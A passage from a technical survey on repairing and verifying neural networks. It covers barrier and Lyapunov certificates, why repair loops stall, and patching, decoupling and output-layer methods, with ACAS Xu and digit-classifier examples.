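The likelihood that a failed repair problem was impossible depends on the loop and on the specification. Two thirds of SpecRepair's failures at the stricter limit were on impossible problems, compared with about one in eight of Ouroboros's failures at the looser limit. The success rates also count models that met the limit before any repair, so they overstate how often the loops fixed something, but this doesn't affect the proportion of failures that were on impossible problems.

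The exact method doesn't apply to networks with hidden layers. Their worst inputs may not be at the ends of the region. Even for a fixed list of inputs, the removal problem involves products of unknown weights, so it can have many local minima.

Boetius and colleagues define the counterexample-removal step of their repair loop as finding a local minimum. They tried to repair networks for handwritten digits, aircraft collision avoidance and particle collisions. Some repairs failed, and no exact solver was available to determine whether a repair existed in those cases. The answer is known only in special cases. For example, a network with constant outputs satisfies the ACAS Xu property φ2, and accuracy was a preference rather than a requirement, so any failure on φ2 is a failure of the search.

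### Changing the network while the specification stays fixed

When no exact solver is available, researchers usually train networks of several sizes on the same specification. In the MNIST experiments that Bubeck and Sellke compared with their law of robustness, networks reached good accuracy under adversarial attack only above a certain size. Either a capacity limit or a training method that works better on larger networks would produce such a threshold, and varying the size alone can't distinguish the two.

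Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, report a sweep that also varies the verification settings. Their networks prove things about dynamical systems, whose state x changes over time at a rate f(x). To show that a system starting in one region never enters an unsafe region, it is enough to find a barrier function B with three properties:

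- B is positive everywhere in the unsafe region.
- B is zero or negative everywhere in the starting region.
- Wherever B is zero, its value falls as the system moves, meaning ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0.

A trajectory from the starting region to the unsafe region would have to cross B = 0 upwards, which the third property forbids. The specification consists only of these properties, with no accuracy requirement, and a constant function can't satisfy them.

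Kranzlmüller and colleagues compute guaranteed bounds over whole regions and train on those bounds instead of collecting counterexamples. When the loss reaches zero, the bounds prove all three properties. For the third property, the method has to enclose the set where B = 0 in many small pieces. The user chooses how many rounds of splitting to do and how many splits to make in each.

The experiments used three networks on three systems, with ten random starting points each and a limit of 10,000 training epochs. The smallest network has no activation function, so it computes an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant). The second has one hidden layer of eight neurons, and the third has two hidden layers of five neurons each. The table shows how many of the ten runs succeeded under each setting for the cutting.

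| System | Network | 1 round, 8 splits | 2 rounds, 4 splits | 2 rounds, 8 splits | 4 rounds, 2 splits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, 4 variables | affine | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | one hidden layer | 4 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| | two hidden layers | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Cubic, 3 variables | affine | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| | one hidden layer | 0 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| | two hidden layers | 0 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
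| Exponential, 2 variables | affine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | one hidden layer | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| | two hidden layers | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

On the cubic system, the network with one hidden layer failed ten times out of ten under the first setting and succeeded ten times out of ten under the last two, with the same specification, architecture and training settings. In the first column, the two larger networks failed every time and the affine one succeeded twice, so someone who had only that column might have concluded that the problem was nearly impossible, or that small networks suit it best.

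On the linear system, the affine network always succeeded, while the larger ones often failed even though they also have suitable weights. A network with hidden layers can approximate an affine function and its slopes as closely as necessary on a bounded region. Some runs may have stopped too early, since the deepest network's three successful runs in the third setting took 7,531 epochs on average, close to the limit of 10,000.

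### Forty failures on a problem with a solution

The affine network failed in all 40 runs on the exponential system. Kranzlmüller and colleagues conclude that the network isn't expressive enough, but the system as they print it has an affine barrier function.

The two variables lie in [−2, 2] and change at the rates e^(−x₁) + x₂ − 1 and −sin²x₁. The starting region is [−0.9, −0.1]² and the unsafe region is [0.4, 1]². Take

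B(x) = x₂ − 0.1x₁ − 0.2.

1. In the unsafe region, B is smallest at (1, 0.4), where it equals 0.1.
2. In the starting region, B is largest at (−0.9, −0.1), where it equals −0.21.
3. Where B = 0, x₂ equals 0.2 + 0.1x₁, and B changes at the rate −sin²x₁ − 0.1(e^(−x₁) − 0.8 + 0.1x₁). Since e^(−x₁) is at least 1 − x₁, this rate is at most −0.02 + 0.09x₁ − sin²x₁.

The last expression is negative when x₁ ≤ 0. For x₁ between 0 and 2, sin x₁ is at least 0.45x₁, so the rate is at most −0.02 + 0.09x₁ − 0.2x₁². This quadratic has no real roots and is always negative. All three properties therefore hold, and the 40 failures are not evidence about expressiveness.

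Loose bounds could explain these failures. Suppose a method cuts the line B = 0 into pieces and bounds each term of the rate separately. On the piece where x₁ runs from 0 to 0.5, sin²x₁ can be as small as 0 and the other term can be as large as 0.019, so the method can't rule out a positive rate, although the true rate is never above −0.01. With pieces 0.2 wide, every bound is negative and the proof succeeds. Gradient descent may also have failed to find the right weights.

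The way a tool represents the regions can even make a solvable problem contradictory. In another benchmark, Darboux, the unsafe region is the set where x₁ + x₂² ≤ 0, and the starting region has x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [1, 2]. These regions don't touch. Kranzlmüller and colleagues compare two tools that accept only boxes, and both fail. They attribute this to a box being a poor fit for a region with a curved edge. The smallest box around the part of the unsafe region inside the state space has x₁ in [−2, 0] and x₂ in [−√2, √2], so it contains the point (0, 1.2), which is also in the starting region. No solution exists for the boxes, because B would have to be both positive and non-positive at that point. The new method, which encloses the unsafe region more tightly, succeeded in all ten runs.

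### Restarts

When some runs succeed and others fail with the same network and settings, suitable weights exist and the failed runs did not find them. FOSSIL, a tool that runs a counterexample loop to find barrier functions, succeeded in 7 of 10 runs on a linear system with six variables and in 8 of 10 on one with eight. The loops took 11 and 17 rounds on average, with up to 1,000 training epochs per round. On their own, the three failed runs on the six-variable system would have looked like evidence that the network was too small.

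When every run fails, the number of runs gives only an upper bound on the chance of success per run. If that chance were above about 26%, ten failures would have a probability below 5%. Ten failures are compatible with a success rate of 10% or zero. At a success rate of 30%, which the deepest network achieved on the linear system under two of the settings, it takes nine runs to get a 95% chance of at least one success.

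### When the verifier stalls

Similar questions arise for Lyapunov functions, which are used to show that a system is stable, meaning that it tends to return to a resting point. A Lyapunov function is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else in the region, and decreasing along every trajectory. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) trains ReLU networks to be such functions in a counterexample loop. Its verifier finds every linear piece of the network in the region and checks each one separately, so it can return a counterexample from every piece that breaks the requirement.

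Hyperlyve's developers compared it with α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the verifiers that came first and second in a 2026 competition, and gave each tool one hour. For a two-link robot arm, both competitors ran out of time on a function that was already valid, which Hyperlyve confirmed in 143 seconds. A candidate from late in training broke the requirement in only one piece. Hyperlyve found that counterexample in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 3,160 seconds, while Vibecheck didn't find it within the hour. Although the developers were testing their own tool, the comparison shows how a loop can stall when it already has a solution. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), α,β-CROWN returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown" and by default stops after 360 seconds. With that limit, it would have returned "unknown" for the valid function.

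The verifier may also be unable to prove part of the requirement, whatever the network. The rate of decrease is exactly zero at the resting point, so there is too little slack close to it to absorb rounding errors, and a proof there is impossible. A loop that required one would never finish, so tools exclude a small neighbourhood of the resting point, with radius 10⁻⁶ in Hyperlyve and about 10⁻⁴ in FOSSIL.

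### A timeout on a solvable problem, and a proof for an unsolvable one

In one of the test systems, x₁ and x₂ change at the rates −x₁ + x₁x₂ and −x₂. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved that no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for this system on the whole plane. FOSSIL's networks square the weighted sums in their hidden neurons, which makes their outputs polynomials, so no FOSSIL network of any size can be a Lyapunov function for the system on the whole plane.

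In the experiments the region is bounded, and FOSSIL used one hidden layer of six neurons. It took 12 seconds when both variables were in [−10, 10]. When x₁ could range over [−100, 100], it ran out of time after an hour. Given the theorem, it would be natural to suspect that the larger problem has no quadratic solution, but it does. For V = x₁² + cx₂², the rate of change is

−2(x₁²(1 − x₂) + cx₂²).

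This is negative away from the resting point if x₂ ≤ 1. If x₂ > 1, it is negative as long as c > x₁²(x₂ − 1)/x₂². The fraction (x₂ − 1)/x₂² is at most 1/4, so c must exceed a quarter of the largest x₁². That means c > 25 for the smaller region and c > 2,500 for the larger one.

Two of the six neurons are enough, since x₁² + (51x₂)² has c = 2,601. The larger region needs one neuron's weight to be about 50 times the other's, compared with 5 times for the smaller region. This may be why the search failed. The required ratio grows without limit as the region grows, and no value of c is large enough for the whole plane.

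Yarbrough and colleagues solved the larger problem in 19 seconds with two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons. Their loop holds the biases of the first layer at zero so that the bends of those neurons meet at the resting point, which means not every weight can change. They say that this may make the network less expressive, but training converged faster and more reliably.

Some architectures are provably too small for any choice of weights to satisfy the specification. Suppose there are p variables, the region surrounds the resting point, and the first layer has at most p neurons without biases. Then some small nonzero x gives every neuron a weighted sum of zero or less, so no neuron is active and V(x) equals V(0), which is zero. V must be positive at x, so the first layer needs at least p + 1 neurons. The robot arm has four variables, and its network has 14 first-layer neurons. The argument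 doesn't cover the paper's epidemic models, because infection levels can't be negative and the region therefore lies on one side of the resting point. Eight first-layer neurons were enough for the ten variables in those models.

### What more runs and larger networks can show

A verified success proves that suitable weights exist for that architecture and for every wider network of the same depth, because the extra neurons can have outgoing weights of zero. If a wider network then fails, the search missed weights that exist. In the previous section, fine-tuning fit all 752 images, which proved that suitable weights exist for SqueezeNet.

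If the wider network succeeds and the narrower one doesn't, the requirements are consistent, but the narrower network may still have weights that satisfy them. Longer runs can turn a failure into a success, but even a failure after 100,000 epochs doesn't prove that no suitable weights exist. If runs fail at every size, it remains unknown whether the requirements are consistent.

Failing to find a barrier or Lyapunov function is also weak evidence that the system lacks the desired property. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes such functions as sufficient proofs, meaning that the system has the property if one exists. A separate theorem is needed to show the converse, that a function exists whenever the system has the property. Abate calls the study of such results for probabilistic programs newer and less explored. By contrast,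 a single trajectory from the starting region into the unsafe one proves that no barrier function of any kind exists.

A control experiment can measure how often a loop misses solutions. One takes a network of the same architecture with known weights, writes a specification that it satisfies with some slack, and runs the loop from other starting weights. Since a solution exists, any failure comes from the search. The planted problems may be easier or harder than the real one, so the miss rate is only a rough guide. But if the loop fails on most of them, its failure on the real problem is no reason to call that problem impossible.

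### An order of tests for a stalled loop

It makes sense to start with the tests that cost least and could make the others unnecessary.

1. Look at the verifier's last answer. If it is "unknown", the current weights may already be a solution, so give the verifier more time, finer splits or a different method, and run a falsifier alongside it.
2. Check the current weights against every counterexample found so far. If old ones are still violated, the training step is failing. If all of them are fixed and new ones keep appearing, switch to most-violating counterexamples, which can expose an impossible problem sooner.
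3. Test the requirements for contradictions, using the regions exactly as the tool encodes them. For a dynamical system, also simulate trajectories from the starting region.
4. Drop the regions and try to satisfy the requirements only at the counterexamples and accuracy points. Solve for the last layer exactly, then train all the weights from several starting points.
5. If that fails, train a network with one hidden layer that has more neurons than the list has inputs. Suitable weights certainly exist for it if each input has an allowed output, so a failure here points to the training method. If it succeeds, try sizes between this network and the original.
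6. If the original size keeps failing on the list while larger networks succeed, try to prove that it is too small. Remove inputs from the list for as long as training still fails, then give the shortest list to an exact solver with a cap on the weights.

Shortening the list of inputs helps because the number of possible activation patterns can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The solver may also find weights that training missed, in which case those inputs do not rule out a repair and the loop can continue from the new weights.

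## Changing the architecture instead of retraining

If no weights satisfy a consistent specification, the network needs a different architecture. The smallest change adds one neuron, and the largest gives each troublesome region its own copy of the network. These changes differ in which inputs they affect, how much the network grows, and which kinds of infeasibility they remove.

### Adding neurons to a frozen layer

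In the running example, the network with frozen hidden neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(x + 1) has no solution because its output is a straight line between 0 and 1. Suppose we add a third hidden neuron, ReLU(x − 0.5), with an outgoing weight of zero. The network still computes the same function, but the last layer now has one more weight to adjust, and

f(x) = 0.1 + 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

meets the specification. It equals 0.1 at x = 0 and x = 1, and exactly 1 at both ends of [0.45, 0.55].

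The Farkas certificate for the frozen network multiplied the requirements at 0, 1 and 0.5 by 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Adding them cancelled all the last-layer weights and left a contradiction. The new neuron outputs 0, 0.5 and 0 at those inputs, so if its outgoing weight is v₃, the same sum now gives 0.25 v₃ ≤ −0.9. This is no longer a contradiction, but it requires v₃ ≤ −3.6. Safety over the whole interval requires v₃ ≤ −4.

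This calculation can test a candidate neuron h before it is added. If h(0)/2 + h(1)/2 − h(0.5) is zero, the old certificate still holds and adding h does not help. This happens for every neuron ReLU(x − t) whose bend t lies outside the interval from 0 to 1. Any bend inside the interval makes the problem solvable, though a bend close to 0 or 1 needs a large weight. For t up to 0.5, the outgoing weight must be at least 2/t in size, so a neuron that bends at 0.01 needs a weight of −200 or below, which may exceed a cap on weight size.

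For a finite list of n distinct inputs, n − 1 new neurons are always enough if each input has an allowed output:

1. Choose a direction w in which the inputs have different projections, and sort them so that p₁ < p₂ < … < pₙ.
2. Add the neurons ReLU(w·x − p₁), …, ReLU(w·x − pₙ₋₁).
3. Use the last layer's bias to set the output at the first input, where all the new neurons are zero.
4. Use the first new neuron's outgoing weight to set the output at the second input. This doesn't change the output at the first. Continue in the same way through the list.

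The construction only controls the listed inputs, so a repair loop that uses it may have to add a neuron for every new counterexample. The new neurons must also read values that differ between the inputs. If two inputs have the same features, they have to read from an earlier layer or from the network's input.

Widening also changes the network's output on inputs that didn't need repair. A ReLU neuron is active on half of the input space, so the repaired function above keeps falling to the right of 0.5 and reaches −3.9 at x = 3.

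### Patches for single linear regions

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, add a small network that is active only in and near the region that breaks the property. Their tool, REASSURE, starts from a counterexample and computes the linear region A around it, which a list of inequalities aᵢx ≤ bᵢ describes. The patch has two parts:

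- **An affine function p(x) = cx + d.** A linear program chooses the p with the smallest maximum size on A for which f + p gives an allowed output everywhere on A.
- **A support network s(x).** It outputs 1 on A and drops to 0 just outside. For each inequality it computes g(bᵢ − aᵢx), where g(z) = ReLU(γz + 1) − ReLU(γz). This is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if the input breaks it by 1/γ or more. If there are m inequalities, s is ReLU(sum of these values − m + 1).

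With K as an upper bound on the size of p over the whole input space, the patch adds

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·s(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·s(x) − K).

On A, s is 1 and h equals ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), which is p. Where s is 0, both terms are zero, so the network's output doesn't change. The patched network is still a continuous ReLU network.

Fu and Li illustrate this with a network that must output values in [0, 2] on the unit square. It computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 1 in the faulty region, which gives 3 at (1, 1). Their published patch, −x₁/2 − x₂/2, lowers the output at that corner to 2, but it also lowers the output at another corner of the region, (0.2, 0.4), from 0 to −0.3, which is below the allowed range. The alternative method in their appendix produces a patch that works, 1/3 − x₁ − x₂/3, which scales the output by 2/3.

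Fu and Li prove that for a large enough γ, a patch doesn't turn a correct region into an incorrect one. They leave how large γ must be to future work, so a user has to check the patched network. A large γ also creates a steep slope at the edge of the region, since the output must change by the full size of the patch over a distance of 1/γ.

### What completeness means for patches

Fu and Li call their method complete because a patch always exists. The network f is affine on A, so an affine patch p can make f + p equal any constant there, including an allowed output. This is the constant-output solution from the first section, applied to one region at a time. It works only if the whole region has the same output requirement.

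The guarantee fails when different points of a region have different requirements. In an example from Tao and colleagues, f(2.5) must be at most 0.4, f(3) at least 0.5 and f(3.5) at most 0.5, and all three inputs lie in one linear region. After an affine patch, f is still a straight line there, so f(3) is the average of the other two outputs, which is at most 0.45. They report that REASSURE doesn't detect the conflict and returns an incorrect network. Overlapping input regions with different specifications cause the same failure. Two neighbouring faulty regions with different specifications can also produce outputs on their common border that satisfy neither. Fu and Li's proof doesn't cover these cases because it assumes one convex output set, in which any blend of two allowed outputs is also allowed.

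The running example has the same problem. If the frozen network outputs 0 everywhere, [0, 1] lies inside a single linear region, and an affine patch on that region can't satisfy both the accuracy and safety requirements. But the construction only requires the network to be linear on A, so A can be smaller than a full linear region. With A = [0.45, 0.55], p = 1, K = 1 and γ = 10, the patch outputs 1 on A and falls to 0 at 0.35 and 0.65. This repair takes seven ReLUs, while widening takes one, but it changes nothing outside [0.35, 0.65].

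### How patches grow

Fu and Li tested patches on HCAS, a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs and about 3,000 parameters. The network had to advise "strong right" when an intruder was near and approaching from the left, and it violated this requirement in 87 linear regions. Patches fixed all 87 in about 2.5 seconds, and accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%.

Fu and Li checked for side effects in 79 regions where the network obeyed the mirror-image property. The patches preserved the property in all of them. Repairing the last layer of a decoupled network broke the property in 66% of the regions and reduced accuracy to 70.5%. Repairing its first layer broke the property in 8% at an intermediate stage but in none once the repair included all 87 regions, and accuracy fell to 85.6%.

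Removing redundant inequalities left an average of 3.28 per region, and each patch added 66 parameters. The 87 patches therefore added about 5,700 parameters and almost tripled the size of the network.

Networks with many inputs grow much more. Tao and colleagues count 164,851 new parameters per region for a digit classifier that originally had 89,610, if redundant inequalities are kept. When they patched 500 regions of a deeper digit classifier, it grew from 150,210 parameters to 318 million, and evaluating one image took a minute and 8 GB of GPU memory. Removing redundant inequalities would reduce these figures by an amount that depends on the shapes of the regions.

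The total also depends on how many regions violate the property. Tao and colleagues point out that REASSURE cannot find all the faulty regions inside an input region, so in practice it repairs regions around known counterexamples.

A patch can instead start from a hidden layer, which has fewer values than the input. Fu and Li did this for a version of AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters. Each patch added about 500,000 parameters, 0.1% of what a patch from the input layer would have needed. After they repaired the network on 50 images, its accuracy was 81.3%, compared with 83.1% before the repair and 68.9% after a decoupled repair. A patch that starts from a hidden layer is local only in feature space, and the limits of frozen layers apply to it again.

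### Networks whose output can jump

*Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that uses different weights for different regions of the input space. If a verifier can't prove the property on a region, the tool splits the region in half and tries again on each part. When a part can't be split further, the tool finds a counterexample there and selects the neuron whose output has the largest effect on the violation. It replaces that neuron's output with a constant that reduces the violation, then repeats this with other neurons until the verifier can prove the property on that part. At run time, a gate sends each input to the copy of the network repaired for the part it lies in, or to the original network if it lies outside all repaired parts.

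Dong and colleagues applied this to 36 violations of ACAS Xu properties and report repairing 98.46% of the parts. They completed 32 of the 36 repair tasks, leaving six parts unrepaired in the other four. Each part involves a single property, which a copy of the network with constant outputs would satisfy, so these failures came from the search or the verifier. The search could change at most 15 of the 300 neurons in each copy.

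The repaired networks agreed with the originals on 97.5% of sampled inputs where the originals already satisfied the property. This agreement depends heavily on the gates. When Dong and colleagues applied repairs for small neighbourhoods of single images to the whole CIFAR-10 test set, their largest network kept only 60% of its original accuracy on average.

Gates also remove a kind of infeasibility that adding neurons can't. No ReLU network can meet both f(x) ≥ 1 on [0.45, 0.55] and f(x) ≤ 0.1 on (0.55, 1], but a gate at 0.55 that switches between two copies of the network can. However, almost identical inputs on either side of the gate can get very different outputs. If the inputs come from noisy sensors, the network may switch back and forth between those outputs.

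A repaired decoupled network can also jump, as in Sotoudeh and Thakur's example, but only where the original network had a bend. The user can place a gate anywhere. The frozen two-neuron network has no bend between 0 and 1, so decoupling it doesn't help with the running example.

Decoupling turns single-layer repair into a linear program, but a simple implementation doubles the size of the network. Tao and colleagues note that it's enough to store the original network and the repaired layer.

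### Output layers that enforce the property

Another approach is to add a final step that makes the property hold for any weights. In the running example, let

b(x) = 1 − 10 ReLU(0.45 − x) − 10 ReLU(x − 0.55),

which is 1 on [0.45, 0.55] and −3.5 at x = 0 and x = 1. Replace the network's output f(x) with the larger of f(x) and b(x), which three more ReLUs can compute as

b(x) + ReLU(f(x) − b(x)).

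On the safety region, this is at least 1 whatever the value of f(x). At 0 and 1, it equals f(x) if f(x) is at least −3.5. The frozen network only has to meet the accuracy constraints, which it does by outputting 0.

How the formula is written affects verification. With b(x) + ReLU(f(x) − b(x)), interval arithmetic finds that on [0.45, 0.55] b(x) is exactly 1 and the ReLU is at least 0, which proves the property for any weights. The expression f(x) + ReLU(b(x) − f(x)) computes the same function, but if f ranges over [0, 0.5], interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of only 0.5. To check another property, a verifier still has to analyse both f and the added layer.

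Accuracy points near the edge of the safety region can conflict with the added layer. If f(0.42) had to be at most 0.1, the requirement would fail because b is 0.7 there. To meet it, the slope of b would have to be at least 30 instead of 10.

*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* describes such a layer for classifiers. It enforces rules of the form "if the input satisfies P, the scores must satisfy Q". P can be any condition that a program can check, and Q combines comparisons between scores using "and" and "or". For each input, the layer finds the rules that apply and reorders the scores if they violate any of those rules. The layer is differentiable, so training can take the correction into account.

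Nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties have this form. The exception, φ1, limits the value of a score instead of comparing scores. The layer handles φ8 easily because it allows "or" in Q, which a linear program can't encode.

The layer keeps the network's top class whenever some allowed order has that class on top. It therefore replaces only wrong answers, unless the property forbids a correct one. The replacement may also be wrong, but it obeys the property. The reported overhead is 0.26 to 0.82 milliseconds and depends on the rules and the number of classes, but not on the size of the network. Finding an order that satisfies arbitrary rules is NP-complete, though according to the paper, hard cases should be rare in practice.

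A system can violate a specification that its network satisfies. ACAS Xu doesn't know the exact state of an encounter, so it averages the network's scores over several possible states. Suppose higher scores are better, and "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score in either of two equally likely states. Scores of (5, 6, 0) and (5, 0, 6) for "clear of conflict", "left" and "right" satisfy this requirement. But the averages are (5, 3, 3), so the system chooses "clear of conflict". This problem affects every method that repairs only the network.

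### The case for keeping the architecture

The ACAS Xu networks were designed to save memory, and a repair that enlarges them for every faulty region loses part of that saving. Changing only the weights requires no new code or memory, and Tao and colleagues note that existing verifiers can check the repaired network without modification.

Tao and colleagues measured how long a digit classifier takes to process 10,000 images. The original and their repaired version each took 0.2 seconds, and the decoupled network took 0.35 seconds. A patched network took longer the more patched regions it had.

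Patching is likely to slow verification more than it slows the network itself, because worst-case verification time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. A patch for an average HCAS region needs about 17 ReLUs: two for each inequality, one for the support network and two for each of the five outputs. Patching 87 regions therefore adds about 1,500 ReLUs to the original 125. Most of the added ReLUs have a fixed state far from their region, so a verifier can often eliminate them quickly. Neither Fu and Li nor Tao and colleagues report verification times for patched networks.

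Tao and colleagues also compared the methods on digit classifiers that had to classify 100 fog-corrupted images correctly, and every method fixed all 100. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each repair lost on ordinary digits and gained on 9,000 other foggy ones. The lookup table only stores the right answers for the 100 images.

| Network | Method | Lost on ordinary digits | Gained on other foggy digits | Repair time |
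| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 layers, width 100 | architecture-preserving | 1.3 | 31.5 | 5 s |
| | decoupled | 2.1 | 23.3 | 187 s |
| | patches | 0 | 0 | 490 s |
| | lookup table | 0 | 0 | under 1 s |
| 9 layers, width 200 | architecture-preserving | 1.4 | 24.7 | 372 s |
| | decoupled | 3.9 | 6.6 | 15 s |
| | patches | 0 | 0 | 15,356 s |
| | lookup table | 0 | 0 | under 1 s |

On this test, a lookup table could do everything the patches did, and faster. Similarly, in Fu and Li's own digit experiment, patching 100 misclassified test images raised test accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%, which is exactly the 100 patched images out of 10,000. Unlike a table, patches cover a whole region around each image, but few other images fall inside those regions.

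The architecture-preserving method can also cover full regions. Tao and colleagues repaired the ACAS Xu network N₂,₉ on the entire input space of its five properties in 102 seconds. They don't report how well the repaired network still chooses between advisories. For a smaller repair of the same network, they report that 0.6% of the points that had obeyed the properties no longer did, and that all the test points that had violated them now obeyed. A network with constant outputs would score 0% and 100% on these two measures, so these measures give little information about accuracy.

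In the example with inputs 2.5, 3 and 3.5, patches and decoupling both fail, but the architecture-preserving method finds a repair when the user sets it to give the input 2.5 the neuron states that the original network has at 1.5. This moves a bend to between 2.5 and 3, so the three points no longer lie on one straight line.

But no method that keeps the architecture can help when no suitable weights exist for it, and the linear program can fail even when they do, as it did in two of the backdoor settings. The linear program also works poorly with activation functions that aren't piecewise linear. On a digit classifier that uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, repairing 100 images lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by 42 percentage points.

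It therefore makes sense to unfreeze more layers first, then try adding a few neurons. Patches suit networks with a few faulty regions that need exact, local correction. If the property is simple to check at run time and one allowed output is easy to compute from another, adding an output layer usually takes less work than adding neurons or patches.

### Contradictory specifications

No function can satisfy a contradictory specification, so changing the architecture doesn't help. Suppose the running example required f(0.5) ≤ 0.1 as well as f(0.5) ≥ 1. Combining the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.9, which certifies the contradiction. A new neuron would add the same amount to f(0.5) in both inequalities, so its contribution would cancel and the certificate would still hold. In the frozen network's certificate, the contributions cancelled only across three different inputs, so one new neuron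 was enough to break it.

The methods handle contradictory requirements differently. A linear program for a widened last layer reports infeasibility. Tao and colleagues found that REASSURE may, without warning, return a network that breaks one of the requirements. The self-correcting layer returns a "no answer" output exactly at the inputs where the applicable rules have no common solution. For example, if class A must score higher for x ≤ 0.5 and class B must score higher for x ≥ 0.5, it abstains only at x = 0.5.

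Abstaining effectively changes the specification, because it adds an output that the original requirements didn't include and that the rest of the system must be able to handle. Dong and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when an input falls in a part of the input space that their tool couldn't repair. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* argues that an unmanned aircraft can't stop computing in flight. For such a system, someone has to resolve the contradiction in the requirements before deployment.
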